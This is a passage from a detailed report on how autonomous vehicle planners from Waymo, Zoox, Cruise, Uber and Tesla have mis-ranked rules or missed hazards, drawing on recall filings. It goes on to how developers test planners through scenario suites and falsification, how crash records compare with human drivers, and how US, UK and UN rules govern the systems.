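The number of vehicles also varies between reports. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a figure of 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The higher figure is more credible. It includes cars with the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while 3,871 is exactly the number in the June recall, which covered only the fifth. The official investigations and recalls therefore have four different vehicle counts:

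| Action | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| School-bus recall (25E084), December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Construction-zone recall (26E035), June 2026 | 3,871 |
| School-bus recall query (RQ26006), November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Closed-lane recall (26E086), November 2026 | 4,488 |

Rivers believes that the recall for manual traffic control also covers all 4,488.

Waymo said the 11 closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries. The company was still working on a lasting software fix when it filed, and for now it is keeping the cars off freeways. Such a restriction works whatever caused the events, as long as the company enforces it.

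The cause of the autumn events is no clearer than that of the May ones. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, attributing it to the DMV but linking to Waymo's recall report. "Improperly recognizing" describes a recognition failure, but "failing to avoid" could describe either the result of that failure or cars that recognised a closure and entered anyway. The quoted words don't mention other freeway hazards, but this omission doesn't show that Waymo had ruled out the priority fault.

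### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

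Neither article explains why the car moved. One possibility is that the officer's command expired when the officer disappeared from view. In temporal logic, an engineer could write the duty to obey a stop signal in two ways:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stop signal in view}\rightarrow\text{stopped}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stop signal in view}\rightarrow(\text{stopped}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{waved on})\big)$$

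Under the first rule, the car must stay stopped only while it can see the officer's signal. If a bus blocks its view, the car no longer has to stay stopped and could enter the junction on a green light. Under the second rule, the car must wait until the officer waves it on. That is safer when the view is briefly blocked, but the car would wait forever if the officer had finished and left, so the rule would also need another condition that ends the wait.

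If the first rule was at fault, the order of priority may have been correct. The software could rank an officer's directions above a traffic light and still follow the light once it had lost track of the officer. Of the three kinds of failure, this would be closest to an unrecognised hazard, because the software no longer registered a command that still applied. The articles don't give enough detail to confirm this, and two rules may actually have conflicted.

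### Zoox: avoiding one obstruction and creating another

Zoox's recall of December 2025 had several causes. On 26 August, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped briefly in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had identified 62 instances, about four a week, in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including test vehicles with a human driver, and Zoox knew of no resulting collisions.

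Zoox gives three types of cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025):

- The software mislabelled double-parked vehicles.
- The route changed unexpectedly.
- The car made "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic".

The last cause is the closest to one rule overriding another. Drivers shouldn't stop in the middle of a junction. Suppose a Zoox car has entered a junction and the lane beyond it is full. It can stay where it is and block the cross traffic, or move aside and cross a lane line. If it moves aside and then has to stop in front of the oncoming lane, it causes a more dangerous obstruction than if it had stayed.

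But Zoox's phrase "poorly executed" fits a badly planned trajectory at least as well as a mistaken ranking of priorities. Briefly crossing a line to clear a junction may be the right choice if the oncoming lane is empty and there is room to finish the manoeuvre. The car may have had a reasonable aim but planned its path badly, for example by misjudging the space it had.

Mislabelling a double-parked vehicle is a recognition failure. If the software mistakes a queue at a red light for a row of parked vehicles, it may cross the line to pass them. An unexpected change of route doesn't fit any of the three kinds well, because a car that suddenly needs to turn right from the wrong position may cross a line even if it has recognised everything around it and its rules are in the right order.

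Zoox doesn't report how many of the 62 crossings had each cause. It released an update for some of the causes on 7 November and another for further causes on 19 December. The report is therefore evidence of a mixture of failures, and it would be wrong to count all 62 crossings as cases in which courtesy to other traffic overrode the lane rule.

### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

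The worst of these cases also involved a car trying to get out of other road users' way. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the second movement in a November 2023 recall report covering 950 vehicles. After a collision, the software could either keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. It misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor scrape with another vehicle, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash.

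The documents mainly suggest that the software did not recognise the hazard. It misclassified the collision and did not detect that a person was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had captured part of the pedestrian's legs but the software failed to identify them. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stopped to investigate.

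The priority was arguably also wrong, because the car had a reason to stay still even without certainty that someone was underneath it. Suppose that moving with a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane. If pulling over does no other harm, staying put is better whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds one in 10,000. After an impact with a pedestrian nearby, the chance is surely higher than that. A planner that acts only on the most likely label, here a side collision, ignores the risk that someone is under the car.

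Cruise doesn't describe the choice in those terms in its report, so this second diagnosis is an inference from the car's behaviour. The company told NHTSA that with its updated software, the car would have stayed stationary.

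## When have cars gone ahead despite a danger or a traffic law?

Some autonomous cars have caused or risked harm by carrying on when they should have slowed or stopped, unlike Cruise's car, which caused harm by trying to get out of the way. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman after its software had tracked her for more than five seconds.

### Uber: a one-second wait to avoid false alarms

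Uber was testing its own driving system in modified Volvo XC90s, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. One of these cars was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

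| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
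| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It instead predicted her path from a typical goal for the new label, which for a bicycle in a lane was to follow the lane. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

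At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner had a path round the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the software declared an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in every emergency, which it called action suppression. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it used the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

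After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left when the emergency began. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But with the increase in braking limited to 5 m/s³, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, so the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph. Since it couldn't avoid the collision within both limits, the software would have applied the gradual slowdown anyway.

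The prediction errors used up more time than the delay did. When the software first labelled the woman as a bicycle, the car was nearly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. The crash therefore happened mainly because the software failed to recognise the hazard. The last chance of a much slower impact was then lost because Uber had prioritised avoiding needless hard braking.

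Volvo's emergency braking might have provided that chance, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17, because the slower car gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

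The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Uber's delay depended on an attentive operator, but the company had no adequate way to make sure operators paid attention. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to reduce the force of an impact by braking as hard as the system's limits allow. It also left Volvo's braking available.

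Comfort may also have influenced the design. Streetsblog (2018) cites a report in The Information, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cites the journalist Timothy Lee's explanation that more cautious software brakes needlessly more often, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable. The NTSB's account mentions only false alarms as Uber's reason for the delay.

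### Tesla: an exception that engineers wrote

Tesla's engineers deliberately let some cars break a traffic law. In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" setting to drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. FSD can steer, accelerate and brake, but a driver has to supervise it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass a stop sign without stopping if it met seven conditions:

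1. The setting was on.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every driver has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had enough visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. With the conditions written as $c_1$ to $c_7$, the rule was roughly

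$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{entering junction}\rightarrow \text{has stopped}\;\vee\;(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_7)\big)$$

Tesla's rolling stop was an exception to a hard limit, like the road rule that lets a driver cross a solid line to pass an obstruction. But Tesla's exception came from common practice, not the law. Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* calls the rolling stop a common driving habit that is largely illegal, even in California, where it gets its nickname, the "California stop". A network can learn such habits from recordings of human drivers, but Tesla's engineers chose this one and set its limits.

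Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. A car at this speed poses little risk if it detects everyone. It stops within 2 metres if it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

However, conditions 4 and 5 depend on what the software has detected. If it misses a cyclist, the car can meet all seven conditions and still roll towards the cyclist. A complete stop doesn't depend on detection, and it gives the sensors and the supervising driver more time to spot a cyclist. Rolling also has little benefit, because slowing from 5.6 mph to a stop and speeding up again adds little more than a second to the trip at ordinary rates of braking and acceleration. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, because only a limited group of drivers had the feature.

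Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars and turn the feature off with a software update. In February 2023, it recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions included going straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop, so some cars apparently still failed to stop fully after Tesla removed the written exception.

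### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most of the reports are drivers' complaints, which NHTSA treats as allegations. They cover three main types of behaviour, and some describe more than one:

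| Alleged behaviour | Crash reports from the company | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car apparently stopped completely, then drove into the junction while the light was still red. As with the school buses, the stop makes it less likely that the car missed the signal altogether, but it could have misread the light afterwards, for example by taking another lane's green light for its own. Some drivers complained that the car's screen had shown the wrong signal, which also suggests a recognition failure. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so its layout or signals may have caused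 the software to make errors. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

None of this shows that FSD ranked progress above obeying red lights. A network like the one Tesla describes may have no explicit ranking to inspect. NHTSA is also concentrating on a different question, which is whether the car's manoeuvres are so unexpected that a supervising driver has no time to prevent them. In December 2025, its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for information to help assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

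The investigation was still active in March 2026, according to CBT News. By early December there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed or advanced it, or that it had led to a recall. News reports sometimes confuse it with a separate investigation into how FSD handles poor visibility, which NHTSA has upgraded to an engineering analysis. That one covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that its driver assistance was on, according to Tesla's own data. That doesn't establish why the car failed to stop or why the driver didn't intervene. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000, speed in school zones when the lower limit is in force. The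 petitioner supplied three links to videos. In October, NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant the petition.

### Waymo: slowing for a flood but not stopping

Waymo's flood recall provides clearer evidence that a car detected a danger and still drove into it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. It covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

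Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank. A trade-off between costs could explain the behaviour, but this is an inference. Suppose the planner estimates a probability $p$ that the water is too deep, and gives its three options these expected costs:

$$\text{keep speed}=100p,\qquad \text{slow down}=2+60p,\qquad \text{stop}=10$$

Stopping is risky even if the water is shallow, because a stationary car on a fast road could be hit from behind. With these numbers, the planner keeps its speed when $p$ is below 5%, slows down between 5% and about 13%, and stops above that. A car that estimates a 10% chance of deep water will therefore drive in slowly. This works well if the water is shallow, but if it is deep, the car ends up in the flood.

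Other explanations fit the report equally well. The software may have had a rule to slow for water but no rule to stop for it on faster roads, or it may have badly underestimated the depth. If it underestimated the depth, better estimates would help more than different penalties.

Waymo brought in its weather and map restrictions the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Traffic Technology Today reports that the company also paused its whole San Antonio service, its longest stoppage there until then. Whatever caused the fault, the restrictions make cars less likely to encounter a flood, but they don't change what a car does if it encounters one. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on "additional software safeguards". When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it described the final remedy as under development, and no public filing since then appears to announce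 one.

### Zoox: a fire scene hidden by smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire. The incident outwardly resembled Waymo's flood incident, but the Zoox car had apparently not recognised the danger in time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene and nobody had closed it off with cones. After entering, the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. It then reversed under a remote worker's guidance, and firefighters blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

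Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", especially at emergency scenes. Its report mentions no competing aim, such as making progress or avoiding a stop in traffic, which suggests that the car failed to recognise the smoke rather than followed a wrong priority. The hard braking also suggests that the car reacted once it had detected something. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox found no similar events and no injuries. It first strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fires, then updated the software on 15 July to detect and respond to smoke better.

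### Can a car be too careful?

Developers have good reasons to avoid needless stops. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those cars had braked unnecessarily. Zoox's recall is more direct evidence that false alarms can lead to injuries. The company issued it over unexpected hard braking, after two motorcyclists were hurt in rear-end collisions.

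Stopping for water can also cause trouble. In early May 2026, while Waymo's flood restrictions were in force, one of its cars stalled on a wet road in Austin. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to Traffic Technology Today. In a storm on 18 November, another Waymo stopped in San Francisco in front of water spouting from a manhole. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few lanes still passable and made the traffic jam worse. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused jams that day. The company suspended its Bay Area service, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

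These stops may have blocked other people who needed to get out of the flood, including emergency crews. But a traffic jam is usually much less harmful than a car in deep water, and a planner can account for that difference.

The same comparison applies to emergency braking as to Cruise's decision to pull over. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, including the risk of being hit from behind, the car should brake whenever more than about one alarm in 1,000 is real. On those figures, Uber's worry about false alarms could justify a delay only if real emergencies made up a smaller share of its alarms than that. The companies' case is stronger when the harms are closer in size, such as when a motorcyclist is close behind and the object ahead may be a plastic bag.

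A car can also slow gently before it has identified what is ahead. In Tempe, the Uber car's label for the woman began switching back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact. If the car had then braked at 2 m/s², about as hard as in an ordinary stop, it would have reached her path almost a second later, travelling at about 24 mph. She might have got clear, and if not, the car would have hit her at a much lower speed. But a car that slows for every uncertain label will keep braking and speeding up, unless its perception is good enough to make such labels rare.

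Engineers usually correct a hesitant car by making it drive more assertively. They can let the planner accept smaller gaps, edge forward sooner at junctions or wait less time before passing a slow vehicle. In a planner that uses weighted penalties, they can do this by raising the penalty for delay or lowering the one for getting close to others. But a planner tuned to pass slow vehicles readily might try to pass a patrol car that is deliberately slowing traffic in a traffic break. A Waymo car tried to do so in California, but the cause is unknown, so the incident isn't evidence that Waymo's cars have become too assertive.

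## How are faulty rules and objectives found before and after release?

Before developers release new software, they look for side effects of their changes in simulation and on recorded drives. For example, an engineer who makes a hesitant car more assertive has to check that it still stays behind a patrol car that is holding back traffic. Faults that these tests miss show up later in crash reports, police citations and the company's own monitoring.

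### Scenario suites and replayed drives

A scenario suite is a set of traffic situations that each new version of the software has to handle correctly. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels at which engineers describe a scenario. For a school bus, they might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car waits for a stopped school bus while another vehicle comes up behind |
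| Abstract | The same situation in a formal language that software can check |
| Logical | The bus is 5 to 30 metres ahead and the other vehicle 2 to 20 metres behind |
| Concrete | The bus is 12 metres ahead and the other vehicle 4 metres behind |

If a logical scenario has five such quantities and engineers try ten values of each, they need 100,000 concrete tests.

Engineers can also replay old drives by feeding the recorded sensor data into the new software and comparing its decisions with what the car did at the time. Recordings contain odd details that nobody would think of adding to a simulator. But, as in benchmarks that replay traffic, the recorded drivers can't react if the new software chooses a different path.

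Replay therefore suits some faults better than others. If a car waited for a school bus in the recording but its software now plans to drive off, engineers can identify the fault from that decision alone. Replay can't show whether a more assertive merge would end in a crash, because that depends on how other drivers would respond to it.

### Searching for a broken rule

Instead of running every concrete test, a program can search for one in which the planner breaks a formal rule. Engineers call this falsification. A typical search works as follows:

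1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic and set a range for each quantity in the scenario.
2. The program picks a value for each quantity, and the simulator runs the planner.
3. The program calculates the rule's robustness score, which is negative if the car broke the rule.
4. It picks new values close to those with the lowest scores and runs the simulator again.
5. When a score is negative, it saves the test as a counterexample.

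Suppose the rule is never to hit another vehicle. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second when another car moves in ahead at the same speed and brakes to a stop. The planner responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². The score is the smallest gap between the two cars:

| Test | Gap when the other car moves in | Other car's braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 6 m/s² | 12.5 m |
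| 2 | 20 m | 8 m/s² | 7.8 m |
| 3 | 15 m | 8 m/s² | 2.8 m |
| 4 | 12 m | 8 m/s² | −0.2 m (collision) |

Test 4 is a useful failure because braking at 8 m/s² would have left a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car had moved in only 5 metres ahead, even braking that hard would not have prevented a crash, and the crash would be of little use for evaluating the planner. A search that only tries to cause crashes will find many like this.

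*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports how planners perform in scenarios where a collision is avoidable. In one group, another car brakes dangerously, and the planner has to brake once this becomes visible. Flow Planner, a learned planner, failed in 58% of these scenarios, compared with 9% of the baseline scenarios. Diffusion Planner failed in 15%, compared with 2%. Every failure was a collision that was the planner's fault.

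Planners with hand-written rules fail such tests too. *SafePlanner* (2026) combined 80 transitions between driving situations, taken from the structure of Baidu's Apollo, with 32 types of behaviour by other road users. In 20,635 tests it found 520 hazardous behaviours, about one per 40 tests, and sorted them into 15 categories using Apollo's internal messages and simulator data. The tests reached only 63% of the code's branches (decision coverage), so the untested branches may contain more faults.

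The rule can also be a traffic law. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) wrote traffic laws in signal temporal logic, then varied the behaviour of other vehicles and pedestrians to find situations in which Apollo broke them. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) caused violations of most of the laws it tested just by moving roadside objects, while keeping to road-design guidelines. *ScenicRules* (2026) searched for violations of prioritised rules in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports. It found them in most of these cases, for both a rule-based driver and a trained one.

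Waymo's school-bus fault would be harder to find this way. The car stays stopped in every test until the one in which it drives off, so the scores don't show whether the search is getting closer to the fault. Engineers who can see the planner's internal costs could use those instead. If the planner assigns a cost of 40 to waiting and 50 to driving on, they can search for situations that narrow the difference.

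*TeraSim* (2025) gave Autoware's planner the true positions of everything around it in simulation and still measured a crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate it used for comparison. Perception errors can't explain these crashes, but the measured rate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

Developers can also train on the failures they find. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found hundreds of distinct violations in four driving systems and used some of them to improve a learned system. Tests used for training are no longer independent evidence, because the planner may have learned to pass them without driving better elsewhere. Engineers therefore need to keep other tests out of training.

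### Why retest rules that nobody edited?

The school-bus fault appeared after Waymo changed its prediction software, because rules take their inputs from learned components. Suppose a new predictor lowers the overall error rate from 5% to 4% but raises the rate for cars waiting at school buses from 1% to 20%. If one prediction in 10,000 concerns such a car, that increase adds only 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate, so the new version still looks like an improvement.

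Retraining can also change a network's output in situations unrelated to the new training data, so engineers can't tell from the change itself which rules it will affect. Conflicts between rules are also hard to check by hand, because the 15 rules in nuTonomy's production rulebook form 105 pairs, and the about 200 that Censi and colleagues thought full traffic law would need form 19,900. It is more practical to rerun the whole test suite after every change.

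Engineers should also turn a fault found on the road into a group of new tests. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts with a failed test and varies the conditions while trying to preserve the cause. It runs each variant and compares the log with the original failure. A variant that passes, or fails for a different reason, doesn't confirm the original cause. With enough variants that do share the cause, engineers can check whether a repair fixes that cause or only the recorded case.

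### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that a fault happens less than once per million miles. If the true rate were exactly one per million, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ million miles would be

$$P(0)=e^{-n}$$

For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. The company therefore needs three million miles if there are no events, 4.7 million if there is one, and 6.3 million if there are two.

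A fault that occurs once per five million miles would appear about once a century in a test car that drives 50,000 miles a year, but about every nine days in a fleet that drives four million miles a week. Companies can limit the harm by releasing software to a few cars first. But if 1% of that fleet gets the new version, those cars would drive only 40,000 miles a week, and the fault would take more than two years, on average, to appear.

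Miles are the wrong thing to count for a rule that seldom applies, because three million miles of night driving include hardly any school buses. The same calculation works with encounters instead of miles. If a car encounters 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, this shows with 95% confidence that it illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported human crashes on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

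| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that paper was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

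The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers fail to report about half their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

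That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Deciding which crashes count is subjective, but Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 203 of the 372 counted, more than three times as many as the researchers kept. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%. But the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

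How safe Waymo looks in San Francisco depends heavily on the comparison group. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark, which it raises on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. IIHS does not make this adjustment, so the second column below applies it to the IIHS figures. All rates are injury crashes per million miles for human drivers.

| City | IIHS | IIHS, adjusted | Waymo's benchmark |
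|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high as the adjusted IIHS rate. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts its cars serve, where people crash more. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but much of the 90% reduction in injury crashes depends on it. Against the adjusted IIHS rate, the reduction would be 64%.

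Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet". Waymo also says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatality rates. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without one to show a lower rate.

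With so few events, a single crash can change the result. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) disputes a report claiming that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. One crash makes up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla doing 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killed someone in one of them and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. The human rate predicts about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had been in three, the difference could be chance, since the human rate would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time.

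Teoh and colleagues caution that nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be injured. They also caution that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

Another weakness of the crash record for finding faulty objectives is that Waymo combines data from all its software versions, because splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. A fault that one update introduces and the next removes will therefore barely change the total.

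### A good crash record and broken traffic laws

Waymo knew of no collisions caused by its school-bus fault, although it had received 12 citations. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" when it banned them from freeways, while Waymo stressed that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true. Waymo's published crash comparison doesn't cover freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

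Counting traffic violations reveals a planner's wrong priorities much sooner than counting crashes, because most violations don't cause a crash. Suppose a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child each time. After 100 violations, there is still a 99% chance that no child has been hit.

A fleet can also obey traffic law and still crash more than it should. For example, a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is more likely to be hit from behind. Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. An objective that made the cars brake too readily would lead to more rear-end collisions, but the smaller reduction doesn't prove that the cars brake needlessly, since even a perfect driver can be hit from behind.

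Violations are harder than crashes to compare fairly between autonomous and human-driven cars. A company could count its own cars' violations from their logs, but it would have no equally complete record for human drivers.

### What the law requires in late 2026

US federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect and describe the defect to NHTSA. These reports are the best public evidence about a planner's priorities, and the school-bus report explains one such priority clearly. But companies diagnose their own defects, and they can be vague, as Waymo was in its construction-zone report, or leave the cause blank, as it did in its flood report.

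A separate federal order requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it. Since June 2025, the order has excluded most crashes with only trivial damage. It covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the reports. Companies can redact their accounts of crashes and don't have to publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

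California records violations more directly. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Repeated notices for the same offence could reveal a faulty rule before anyone is hurt, though a notice records only what the car did, not why. The state can also restrict a company's permit before establishing the cause, as it did with the freeway ban.

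Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the average in crash statistics, which include drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone. The government is still working out the details. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), its draft safety principles cover obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably, so they include both following the rules and driving carefully. The two could still conflict, for example if a car can make way for an ambulance only by passing a red light.

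The UN rules for automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, require more evidence from inside the company. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Manufacturers must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that each vehicle needs a data storage system.

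Japan's representative explained that the draft rules relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This makes sense for learned planners, because developers could train them to pass a fixed test. A regulator could use the safety case to ask how the planner ranks a school bus against a vehicle it may be blocking, and check the answer against stored data. The public would learn the answer only if the company or the regulator published it.
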